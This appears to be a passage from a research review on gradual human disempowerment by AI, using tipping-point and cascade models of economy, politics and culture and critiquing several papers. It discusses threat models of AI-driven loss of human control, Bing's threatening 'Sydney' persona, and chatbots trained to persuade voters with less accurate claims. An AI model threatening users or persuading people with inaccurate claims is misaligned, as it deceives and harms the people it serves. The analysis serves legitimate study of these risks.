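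The cusp model could reconcile these findings. A push toward autocracy makes it easier for a democracy to fall and harder for an autocracy to recover. But a democracy far from its threshold can withstand the push, while an autocracy that was close to recovering may stay autocratic. Oil's small average effect on democracies may therefore mean only that most of them were far from their thresholds, and a larger push could still make them fall.

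Oil's effect may also be reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* argues that democracy improves when production falls, which would mean the effect lasts only as long as the oil money. This is less reassuring for AI because, as Drago and Laine point out, AI would not run out like an oil field.

### Unions as political organizations

Unions also give workers influence that does not depend directly on strikes. They donate to candidates, contact voters and help working people run for office. American *right-to-work* laws weaken unions by letting employees in a unionized workplace refuse to pay the union that bargains for them. Supporters say nobody should have to fund an organization they oppose.

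States with these laws differ from other states in many ways, so comparing whole states would be misleading. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, instead compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border. They used presidential elections from 1980 to 2016 and about 200 counties. Seven states adopted right-to-work laws during this period, so the researchers could see how voting changed on one side of the border when the law changed. The equation behind their main estimate is:

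vote share = county's usual level + that year's effect on the pair + β × law

The term *law* is 1 if the county has a right-to-work law and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the law. Suppose the Democratic share falls from 48% to 44% in an Indiana county after the law passes, and from 49% to 48.5% in the Illinois county next to it. The share fell by 4 points in the Indiana county and by half a point in the Illinois county, so the estimated effect is −3.5 points.

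That was in fact the average estimated effect. Turnout also fell, by about 2 percentage points, and unions' share of campaign contributions fell by about 1.25 points. Working-class people became less likely to hold seats in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy moved to the right, including on the minimum wage. Before the laws passed, the paired counties had shown no sign of diverging politically.

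A lower Democratic vote share means the party lost support, but people who vote Republican have not lost influence by doing so. The declines in turnout and in the number of working-class legislators are better evidence of lost power, though the drop in turnout was modest. The laws also left employers needing workers as much as before, so the study measures what happens when workers become less organized and provides little evidence about what would happen if nobody needed their work.

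In *Right to Work or Right to Vote?*, Frymer, Grumbach and Hill found that states with new right-to-work laws fell by about half a standard deviation on an index of electoral democracy, compared with states without them. Only Republican governments had passed such laws in recent decades, so their other policies could have caused the decline. The effect was similar after the researchers accounted for party control, but they still caution that the laws are probably both a cause and a result of democratic decline.

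### Laws written to weaken opponents

Politicians can also weaken unions on purpose. In *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, Hertel-Fernandez studied laws that eight American states passed using model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of legislators and companies. Some of the laws made it harder for public-sector unions to collect dues, and Wisconsin's limited what they could bargain over. Leaders of the groups behind these bills had openly said they wanted to weaken the unions politically.

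After the laws passed, the share of public employees in unions fell by about 5 percentage points, and the largest teachers' union's revenue fell by about 17% of its average level. In national surveys, government workers had reported taking part, on average, in about one of five political activities, such as donating to a campaign or attending a rally. That average fell by 0.31, or nearly a third. Private-sector workers showed no consistent change, which makes a general loss of interest in politics an unlikely explanation.

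Government workers stayed as interested in politics as before, but they were about 12 percentage points less likely to say that a group other than a party had contacted them. Many had apparently taken part in politics because someone asked them to. Even those who did not belong to a union became less active. Hertel-Fernandez warns that something else could have caused both the laws and the unions' decline, since states did not adopt the laws at random.

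These laws are one return link from politics to the economy. Weaker unions elect fewer allies, and legislators who face less opposition can weaken unions further. In the three-domain example, adding such a link more than doubled the chance of a cascade. But self-sustaining decline would require each round to be larger than the last, and the studies do not show this.

Some evidence suggests that the effect can be undone. Hertel-Fernandez compares his result with an earlier study by Flavin and Hartney, in which laws that gave teachers' unions bargaining rights raised teachers' participation by 0.27 activities. The two effects are about the same size in opposite directions, as we would expect if there were no hysteresis. People in Missouri and Michigan could also still use elections to reverse right-to-work laws. Missouri's voters overturned one, and Michigan repealed its own in 2023 after control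 of the legislature changed.

The long decline of American unions is another reason for caution. By 2017, only 6% of private-sector workers belonged to a union. Most of this decline happened before AI could replace many workers, and the United States kept holding competitive elections. Losing this source of influence evidently does not tip a political system by itself.

### Lost power and backlash

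In the Arab Spring, higher unemployment was associated with slightly earlier protests. The right-to-work studies, by contrast, found that fewer people voted or took part in campaigns. This may be because unemployment gave people a grievance, while right-to-work laws took away the organizations that had brought them into politics.

A surge of votes for politicians who promise to protect jobs would be a backlash. It would show that people were angry and could still vote, but not that they could make the winner keep the promise, so researchers would also have to check whether policy changed afterwards. If turnout rose while policy became less responsive to what ordinary voters wanted, researchers who looked only at elections would mistake a loss of power for a revival of democracy.

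Backlash also works against the cascade. If automation provoked voters into taxing AI profits or restoring union rights, the link from the economy to politics would be partly stabilizing. But voters would have to act while elections still decide who governs. Right-to-work laws left voters with that power, which is why Missouri and Michigan could reverse them. Voters would find it much harder to remove an automated security force controlled by a ruler who no longer held fair elections.

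### Power without work

Retired people are perhaps the best counterexample to the idea that political power depends on work. Most of them cannot strike, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Government programs may help create such power. Hertel-Fernandez cites research, including Andrea Campbell's 2003 book on American seniors and the welfare state, showing that policies can increase political participation. A generous income paid to everyone might likewise lead voters to organize to defend it.

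One reply is that retired people live among workers. The government that pays their pensions still needs a working population, and many voters expect to retire or have parents who rely on a pension. Pensioners keep their influence in a society where other people work, so their example does not show what would happen if nearly everyone were in their position. Still, it does show that votes and organization can protect people who have no economic leverage, so anyone who predicts political collapse has to explain why that protection would fail.

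Norway is a similar case at the level of a country. It has large oil revenues, a stable democracy and a national investment fund worth more than 300,000 dollars per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil, and that few countries could copy it. A reply that seems stronger is that oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and the country still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall while its people keep their leverage, so it is a poor test of what happens when people lose that leverage.

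Autocracies with oil show how much can depend on a ruler's choices. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear a revolt, because rulers who feel safe keep the money instead of spending it on the public.

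Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-powered state, which could detect most threats early. Even if it did, a wealthy automated society could improve its citizens' lives without giving them political power, much as Oman's people became far healthier without gaining the power to choose their government. Income and health statistics would then be excellent even if people had lost their political influence, so they could not be used to measure it.

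### How far labor is from losing its leverage

National income figures show no collapse of labor's leverage so far. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that workers receive about 60% of American output, and say this share has been stable for over a century. Government revenue is also far from the rentier pattern. Corporate taxes' share of revenue would have to rise to 2.6 times its 2022 level to match oil's share in Norway, and to 6.5 times that level to match oil's share in Saudi Arabia.

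Labor's share of income is an imperfect measure of leverage, however. Suppose 100 people earn $600 each, and then 90 lose their jobs while the other ten get raises to $6,000 each. Total wages are still $60,000 and labor's share has not changed, but most people have lost their leverage. Counting the people with jobs would reveal this change.

Workers can lose bargaining power before employment falls. Suppose a worker earns 50,000 dollars a year and an AI system that could do the same job costs 200,000. The employer has good reason to grant a raise if the worker threatens to leave. If the cost of the system falls to 52,000, the worker keeps the job at the same pay but can bargain for a raise of at most 2,000. Employment and labor's share of income still look normal, although the worker has lost most of their bargaining power. If the cost then falls slightly further, to below 50,000, the worker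 loses the job too.

The gap between a worker's pay and the cost of a replacement would therefore give an earlier warning than either figure. Economists could estimate it for each job by comparing wages with the full cost of having AI do the same work to the same standard. To assess workers' political leverage, they would need to include the police, soldiers and civil servants who could stop a government by refusing to cooperate, even though they are a small part of the economy.

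## From economic and political change to culture

People look to others when deciding how to act, and this feedback could make culture a tipping element. A police officer thinking of refusing an order will usually want to know whether colleagues would refuse too. People also consider what others are doing before they join a protest, criticize a government or give up a newspaper their friends no longer read.

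### A crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

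If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, somebody still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting in round t, and F(r) is the share of people whose personal threshold is at or below r. The riot stops growing when F(r) equals r.

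Together, these personal thresholds give the crowd its own threshold. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at about four people. If the average falls to 24, nearly everyone joins. Granovetter found a similar effect by keeping the average at 25 and widening the spread. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed 12.2.

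Whether a crowd riots also depends on chance. If a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 and a crowd of 100 gathers at random, there is a 37% chance that it contains nobody willing to start and a further 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody willing to be second. About half of such crowds would therefore produce no rioters or only one, so one quiet year is weak evidence of how discontented a city is.

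Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people sometimes act a little before their threshold or hold back a little after it, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's critical bell curve. Without the errors, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With them, every cascade reached everyone within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early by mistake and filled the gap in thresholds. Cascades in groups of ten stayed unpredictable. One missing person is therefore unlikely to determine whether a cascade spreads through a whole country, but could easily do so in a courtroom or a cabinet.

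### Hidden opinions

The people in Granovetter's crowd can see who is rioting, but they can less easily see who secretly wants to. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modeled people who choose which side to support in public. They weigh the discomfort of pretending against the rewards and punishments for taking a side, which depend on how many others take it.

Suppose that supporting a government nobody openly opposes is worth 10 units in safety and favors, and that honesty is worth 8 units to the government's firmest private opponents. These opponents stay silent. If everyone else came to hate the government just as much, they would all still stay silent, because each would give up 10 units to gain 8. But if a split in the army cut the government's rewards to 7, the firmest opponents would speak out, and each person who did so would make it safer for the next.

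Kuran concludes that a change in private opinion can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself, while a change in rewards and punishments can do both. Once enough people are ready, news of how many others secretly agree can also start a revolution. The claim about private opinion depends on the assumption that even the firmest opponents care more about safety than honesty. If honesty were worth 12 units to them, a shift in opinion could start a revolution by creating more such people.

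The model also produces hysteresis. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly supports the opposition unless people expect its share to exceed 20%. If they do, support rises to 100%. Reversing the revolution would then require expectations to fall from 100% to below 20%.

Some evidence suggests that discontent alone is not enough. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly in which collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was not correlated with the degree of mass discontent. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested the effect of conformity in the laboratory by gradually changing participants' preferences while penalizing them for differing from the group. A threshold model correctly predicted whether groups would abandon a harmful norm in 96% of cases, and many groups kept the norm long after it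 had stopped benefiting them.

Hidden opinions would also explain why revolutions surprise people who have good reason to expect them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applies the theory to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their hostility to communist governments made those governments look invincible to everyone, including others who shared that hostility. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts protests on 13 consecutive Mondays in the East German city of Leipzig, with more than 300,000 people at the peak.

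The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp reports that, judging by surveys from 1990, the East German protesters had overestimated their chance of success. This fits Kuran's account, since even a mistaken belief about the opposition's strength can start a cascade. But the surveys took place after the government had fallen, and people tend to remember having expected an outcome once they know it. Eastern European countries also had a shared driver, the Soviet Union's growing reluctance to send troops, so the order in which their governments fell does not prove that one revolution caused the next.

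Kuran's distinction helps to separate pressure from threshold in culture. For the norm that people, rather than AI systems, should report the news and teach children, the pressure is how much people privately prefer AI in these roles, and the threshold is how strong that preference must be before they openly switch. Changing what people want usually takes argument or experience, whereas a new law or a new employer can suddenly change the consequences of acting on it.

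### Threats that depend on other threats

People who speak out may still be unable to change anything. In *Power Cascades*, Barron, Guo and Ide (2023) define power as the ability to credibly threaten punishment that depends on what a decision-maker does. In their model, people may use their power only because they expect others to use theirs. This is more likely when many people are "die-hard" and would act even if few others did.

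Suppose a government would gain 10 units by canceling an election, and five groups, including civil servants and truck drivers, could each threaten to impose a loss of 3 units. Threats from any four of them would be enough to stop it. If two of the groups are certain to resist whatever the others do, the other three know that only two more threats are needed, so each has a better reason to join.

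If automation halved the damage each group could do, all five together could inflict only 7.5 units, and the government would cancel the election however determined they were. A culture of resistance therefore protects politics only while people can still withhold something the government needs. This would be a joint effect of the kind Ghosh and Shrimali modeled, in which one domain's influence depends on the state of another.

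Barron and colleagues also show that people may hand their power to a third party because doing so commits them to using it. That can strengthen a cascade, but it can also leave one party with a great deal of power. The model is purely theoretical, so it does not estimate how often this happens.

### Overturning a convention

Experiments can directly show a convention tipping. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants met online in pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 people, who earned money for agreeing. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one. The researchers varied the confederates'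 share of the group.

Minorities below about 25% failed to change the convention, and those that reached this share succeeded. In one case, a single extra person was enough to turn failure into success. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with standard economic theory, in which 51% of a group must start a change before the rest will follow.

A quarter can be enough because people judge by limited experience. Suppose everyone chooses the name that more than half of their last 12 partners used. If 25% of the group is committed to the new name, an ordinary participant has about a 1.4% chance of meeting enough of them to switch. If 15% is committed, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else. With a memory of only five partners, the chance at 25% would be about 10%, so the critical share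 depends on how people remember and decide. Centola and colleagues expect it to vary between social settings.

There are other reasons not to assume that the 25% threshold applies throughout society. The participants had no attachment to the names, everyone in a group could meet everyone else, and no authority punished people for switching. Some people would defend a norm such as the right to vote even if most of their neighbors did not. They are a committed minority too, and the experiment did not test what happens when two committed minorities oppose each other.

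Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Between 24 and 200 copies of a model met in random pairs and chose a name from a fixed list. Each copy's prompt included a reward for matching, a penalty for failing to match, and a record of its last few rounds. The groups settled on shared conventions without central instruction. Some conventions won more often than chance would explain, even when a single copy showed no preference among the names. Small committed groups could again overturn an established convention, but the share required differed widely between models.

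The game was far simpler than any real culture, and copies of one model resemble one another more than people do. Still, it shows that testing one AI system alone may not reveal what thousands of them will do together.

The two experiments also suggest a risk that neither tested. In Centola's game, confederates influence other players by meeting them repeatedly. If 30% of the conversations in a society were with copies of the same AI system, and that system always used the same norm, it could act as a committed minority even if its users never met each other. People might discount what they hear from a machine, and to find out whether they do, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with confederates that players know are artificial.

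### How the economy could tip culture

Cultural work depends on people who can pay for it. Suppose a local newspaper costs 900,000 dollars a year to run and has 10,000 subscribers who each pay 100 dollars a year. If 1,500 of them lose their jobs and cancel, revenue falls to 850,000 dollars and the paper closes, so the 8,500 who would have kept paying lose it too.

This link lowers the threshold for switching to AI-written news. The remaining readers may like it no more than before, but with fewer alternatives, a weaker preference is enough to make them switch. As more of them do, others follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect that avoiding AI will become difficult once it handles much of a society's conversation and entertainment, and they compare this to how people already need lawyers to deal with a court.

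Cheap AI-generated work puts pressure on culture even where everyone keeps a job. To measure how lost income affects culture, researchers would therefore have to study places where people lost income for reasons other than AI, and see whether local newspapers, theaters and publishers suffered more there than elsewhere.

The link may be partly stabilizing. People without jobs have more time to write, perform and organize, and AI tools make all three easier. But people can make culture without having much influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern technology to produce and share remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human art could similarly flourish while AI systems and their owners decided what most people saw.

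### How politics could tip culture

A government can affect culture through what people learn, what they can find out about others and what they dare to say. Schooling changes private opinion, so it alters the pressure, usually over a generation. Censorship leaves private opinion as it was but hides how many people disagree. Each person then expects fewer allies, which keeps people from defending a norm in public.

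Fear of punishment works faster. It raises each person's threshold for speaking out, so unpopular changes meet less resistance, which lowers the threshold at which a culture loses its independence. If a government replaced human teachers with an AI system that praised its leaders, parents might object in private but say nothing in public, each taking the others' silence for consent.

Rubin (2014), in *Centralized Institutions and Cascades*, adds that a ruler who controls several kinds of punishment, and can take away both a critic's freedom and livelihood, is better at suppressing dissent after a small shock. Yet large, sudden changes are also more likely under such a ruler. A state that paid most people's income out of AI profits could punish critics economically as well as legally. By this reasoning, its culture would look very stable but could still change abruptly.

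That instability might offer some hope of recovery, since a culture held in place by fear can tip back when the fear lifts. But Kuran's cascades depend on the government knowing no more about private opinion than everyone else does. A ruler who could use AI to infer people's views from their messages and purchases might find the firmest opponents before they found one another. Removing those opponents could prevent a cascade, just as removing the few people with the lowest thresholds prevents the riot in Granovetter's crowd.

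### What people believe they are owed

Culture influences politics through people's sense of what they deserve and what is worth protesting about. If most citizens believe they have a right to choose their government, many will have a low personal threshold for defending that right, and some will defend it no matter what. A politician who wants to cancel an election then needs much more support to succeed. When the belief weakens, the political system's effective threshold falls, even if nobody has yet attacked the system.

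The effect could be sudden, as in the crowd where raising the average personal threshold from 24 to 25 kept nearly everyone from joining. A slight loss of conviction could therefore stop a country's citizens from defending an election, with little change in opinion polls beforehand. This comparison treats citizens as a single crowd, but a real country has many separate groups whose different responses would make the change less abrupt.

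Culture affects the economy mostly through pressure. As long as customers dislike dealing with AI, a company that replaces its staff loses some business. If 20% of customers would leave, replacing the staff has to save more than the profit on those customers. If the share falls to 5%, many more companies will find it worthwhile. Beliefs about work also matter. People who believe income must be earned may be reluctant to demand a share of AI profits, while those who consider it a right may organize to get one. Such demands would be stabilizing, but they work through elections and strikes, so they require political or economic power.

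Nobody has measured the strength of these links. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument for them on how the domains work and on historical examples. The experiments with crowds and conventions support the idea that culture can tip, but they provide little evidence of how far a change in wages or policing would push it.

### Does disempowerment start in culture?

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that the loss of human influence begins in culture. *Memetic capture* is Sahoo's term for AI systems gradually taking over how communities create, choose, pass on and argue about their culture, until the culture no longer serves people and they can no longer tell that it doesn't. AI systems could do this by making more of the stories and images people consume, selecting what reaches them, and replacing the friends and teachers with whom they form their views.

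Sahoo's main argument is that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because culture shapes what people want. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering, but they may experience a cultural change as a change of mind rather than a loss. In Sahoo's account, a culture that no longer serves people leads to bad politics, which leads to bad regulation of the economy. Bad regulation speeds up the use of AI, which changes culture further.

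Because this is a loop, a cascade could begin in any domain, as in the earlier example with three linked domains. Starting the description with culture therefore doesn't show that culture tips first. Culture would come first only if it were more likely than the other domains to tip on its own. Sahoo's argument about concealment gives a reason to expect this, because people are slow to resist what they don't notice. Concealment also makes the claim hard to test, since people might not complain either because they haven't noticed that their culture has been captured or because they are content.

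One of Sahoo's examples is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes threatening persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and news stories spread its conversations, which became part of the text on which companies trained later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of text can bring out similar behavior in other companies' models. The case shows that a cultural pattern can spread through AI training without anyone intending it. But people noticed Sydney within weeks, the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress the persona.

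Sahoo also writes that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. Sahoo cites two works from 2014 for this claim, so they cannot be evidence about elections in the following decade. Recent experiments are better evidence, and they show real but more limited effects.

Conversations with AI can change political opinions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in three countries. A chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training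 a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods tended to make its claims less accurate. About two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

These conversations changed private opinion, so they are evidence of pressure on politics. They did not make people less willing to speak out or less able to act together. In a real campaign, both sides could use such chatbots, and their effects might partly cancel out. But a shift of a few points could matter greatly to a society near its threshold, and newer models may be more persuasive than the ones tested.

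Social media feeds can have lasting effects too. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how often about 1,250 users of X saw posts hostile to their political opponents. After ten days, users' feelings toward the other party had moved by about two points out of 100 in the expected direction. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people toward conservative positions on several issues, but switching it off did not move them back. One reason was that people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow.

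This is closer to hysteresis than anything in the persuasion studies, and it supports Sahoo's view that people may not undo a change in their own culture. But it does not show a threshold, and the users' party loyalties did not change significantly.

In each of these experiments, someone decided what the chatbot would argue for or how the feed would rank posts. Outside the laboratory, a company or a government usually makes that decision. They influence culture by owning the systems or regulating the owners, so the influence runs from the economy and politics to culture at least as much as the other way. Sahoo's account would fit better if AI systems shaped culture in ways that no owner had chosen, as happened briefly with Sydney.

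Sahoo proposes an index that could help to settle the order. It combines the share of popular culture that people make, the share of decisions about distribution that they control, the share of social time they spend with one another and the diversity of what AI produces. The first part is:

human production = 1 − Σ (weight of each field × AI's share of attention in it)

If AI makes 20% of the news people read and half of the music they hear, and news has a weight of 0.6 and music 0.4, the index is 1 − (0.12 + 0.20), or 0.68. The average can hide a collapse in one field, and it counts a song as AI-made even if a musician directed every note. But it does not rely on people noticing their loss. If cultural change comes first, the index should fall, and political institutions should then weaken, in countries where employers and armies still need most people's work.

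## Models of AI-driven disempowerment and their critics

Kulveit and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the economy, politics and culture can prevent a cascade by keeping one another in check. Governments regulate companies, public opinion restrains governments, and customers can refuse to buy. Their paper answers this objection in three parts.

First, one domain's influence on another can harm as easily as protect. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. In the cusp model of Klose and colleagues, a single destabilizing link protects the downstream domain until the upstream domain tips, then harms it. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit explains why the upstream state might change: economies, states and cultures have served people mostly because people were useful to them.

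Second, a domain that protects another can take on some of the other's pressure. If automation leaves most people dependent on state payments, the government protects their income but gains leverage over them. Suppose the economy is under a pressure of 0.5 and politics is under 0.2, each tips at 0.385, and payments move pressure from the economy to politics without changing the total. Shifting 0.12 leaves the economy at 0.38 and politics at 0.32, so neither tips. If politics had started at 0.3, at least one would tip whatever the size of the payments, because the total pressure of 0.8 would exceed the combined threshold of 0.77. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate these quantities, so their argument shows only that redistribution can backfire.

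Third, the incentive to replace people is a shared driver across every domain. AI companies profit from weak regulation, and states compete to develop AI.

### Six links and their signs

Kulveit and colleagues list six links but do not say whether each is positive or negative. The table adds the likely effect of each link once the upstream domain has tipped.

| Link | How the influence works | Likely sign | Support in their paper |
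|---|---|---|---|
| Economy to politics | Lobbying, donations, the state's need for taxpayers and workers | Destabilizing | Argued, using oil states and corporate lobbying |
| Economy to culture | Advertising, ownership of media, funding for the arts | Destabilizing | Argued, partly because AI investors own most of the largest social media sites |
| Politics to culture | Schooling, censorship, public funding | Destabilizing | Argued, using governments that controlled information to justify harm |
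| Politics to economy | Regulation, taxes, property law | Unclear | Partly argued, from competition between states; assumes that the new regime would not restrict automation |
| Culture to politics | Voting, public opinion, revolutions | Unclear | Influence argued, direction mostly assumed |
| Culture to economy | Consumer choices, attitudes to work | Unclear | Influence argued, direction mostly assumed |

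One of their own examples of culture affecting the economy is a stigma that deprives an industry of talent. Such a stigma would slow AI companies, at least while they still needed skilled people.

The three best-supported links form a feed-forward loop that starts in the economy. In the earlier three-domain example, this pattern gave a 3.6% chance of all three domains tipping, compared with 12.1% when all six links were destabilizing. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the return links, whose direction is the least certain part of the argument.

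Critics also question who would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might, but expects the owners of capital to receive the income that workers lose. Human buyers would then still shape culture, and power would become concentrated but stay in human hands. Its guess is that total disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power, if AI systems do what their developers intend.

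A cascade that began with labor's loss of leverage could end in either outcome. The critic's view of culture supports part of the cascade argument. The critic expects culture to stay under human influence while people have money, but thinks it would be in much more danger if people had lost both their economic power and legal protection.

### Accumulating harms and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path that ends more abruptly, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's thought experiment, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake media have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust hampers the response,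 and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In the cusp model, the accumulated harms raise the pressure and the cyberattack is a sudden shock to the state. The size of shock needed to tip the system shrinks as the pressure rises:

| Outside pressure | Smallest shock that tips the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.29 |

A shock of 0.3 would be harmless at the first two pressures but cause a collapse at the third. The attack that brings down a weakened society may therefore be no worse than attacks it has already survived, and preventing that attack would leave the society just as vulnerable to the next.

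Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the economy and the state may work well without responding to what people want. The causes in Kasirzadeh's scenario are also more mixed. Before the trigger, much of the damage comes directly from AI, which acts as a shared driver, and failures spread between systems mostly afterwards. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the thresholds lie and calls for simulations to refine the idea.

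### A simulation of lost capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a related process. Institutions chase visible crises, neglect slow problems and hand more decisions to AI. As they do so, they lose the experts who could challenge its recommendations. The model has two equations:

C(t + 1) = C(t) × (1 − δ × D(t) − α × U(t))

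D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

C is people's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. U is 1 in a year when institutions leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. S measures how strongly AI amplifies whatever attracts attention. The function f makes delegation rise as S rises or as capacity falls, but Sahoo does not give its formula.

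In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates every decision but still exercises its capacity loses 8% of that capacity a year (δ = 0.08). If it also stops exercising the capacity, it loses another 9% (α = 0.09), for a total of 17% a year.

Sahoo describes a collapse that spreads across economic, political and cultural systems. But C is a single number, and the equations don't include separate domains or links between them, so the simulation cannot test whether tipping in one domain causes tipping in another.

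Its main result is that capacity falls below a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard mitigation, such as formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. The paper's figures for the length of the delay are inconsistent. These ranges suggest 10 to 15 years, a chart shows seven, and the sensitivity analysis gives five to ten.

The dates depend on the threshold chosen as the point of no return, and Sahoo gives no number for it. With a steady loss of 8% a year, capacity would fall to half its original level in about 8 years, a quarter in 17 and a tenth in 28. Setting the threshold at a tenth instead of a quarter would therefore delay the point of no return by about as long as the mitigation does.

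Mitigation cannot prevent the collapse in this model because both terms of the equation reduce capacity, C. C must therefore keep falling toward zero while institutions continue to delegate. Sahoo varied δ and α, found collapse times from 8 to 50 years, and took the unchanged endpoint as a sign of robustness, but any positive values would have given the same endpoint. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms lets capacity recover, but these equations cannot produce a recovery.

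Suppose institutions also rebuilt 4% of their missing capacity each year through training and hiring. With an 8% annual loss, capacity would settle at a third of its original level, so it would never fall to a quarter. With a 17% loss, it would settle at about 19%. Whether the collapse is inevitable therefore depends on the rate of rebuilding, which the model leaves out.

### Chosen and measured parameters

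Sahoo defends the values of δ and α by citing research on how people and organizations lose skills, but some of the citations look doubtful. The source for a monthly loss of 10 to 20% in complex skills is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory." A source cited for what organizations lose when people change roles is a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo also wrongly converts monthly losses of 10 to 20% into an annual rate of 8 to 12%. Losing 10% a month means losing about 72% a year.

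The paper's historical test uses US federal spending on prevention, which Sahoo calculates fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Spending is only a rough measure of capacity, and for most of this period governments could not yet delegate much to AI.

With chosen parameters, the simulation can support the claim that if institutions lose capacity every year and never rebuild it, slowing the loss only delays disempowerment. Researchers can also use it to decide what to measure first, such as how fast agencies regain expertise after they stop outsourcing a task. It cannot establish that a government has 15 years to act.

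*Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) instead uses data to infer the signs of links between societal systems. Its results suggest a beneficial loop between innovation and wellbeing and a harmful link from stress to productive capacity. The study treats these links as tendencies whose effects depend on political institutions. This approach would be a better basis for a model of disempowerment, but the data would still come from societies that needed most people's work.

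### The missing stabilizing links

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the models of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies in these models move toward disaster with little organized opposition, although disruptive technology has often provoked such opposition. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. These revolts had little lasting effect, but AI threatens highly skilled professionals who may be better at organizing. American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI.

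Political scientists have faced a similar problem. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik argues that research on how policies reshape politics emphasized how policies win lasting support because it developed in a less polarized era, and urges scholars to pay more attention to backlash.

In terms of the cascade model, Jedlička's objection is that these accounts leave out stabilizing links. For instance, job losses could lead voters to defend elections or to demand limits on AI, which would weaken the shared driver. Leaving out these links can greatly exaggerate the danger. In the three-domain chain, making the first link stabilizing lowered the chance of a full cascade from 2.5% to 0.25%.

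People may also react before anything has tipped. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that is caused by the expectation of superhuman AI and could stop that AI from arriving. The cascade model cannot represent this because each domain responds only to the present state of its neighbors.

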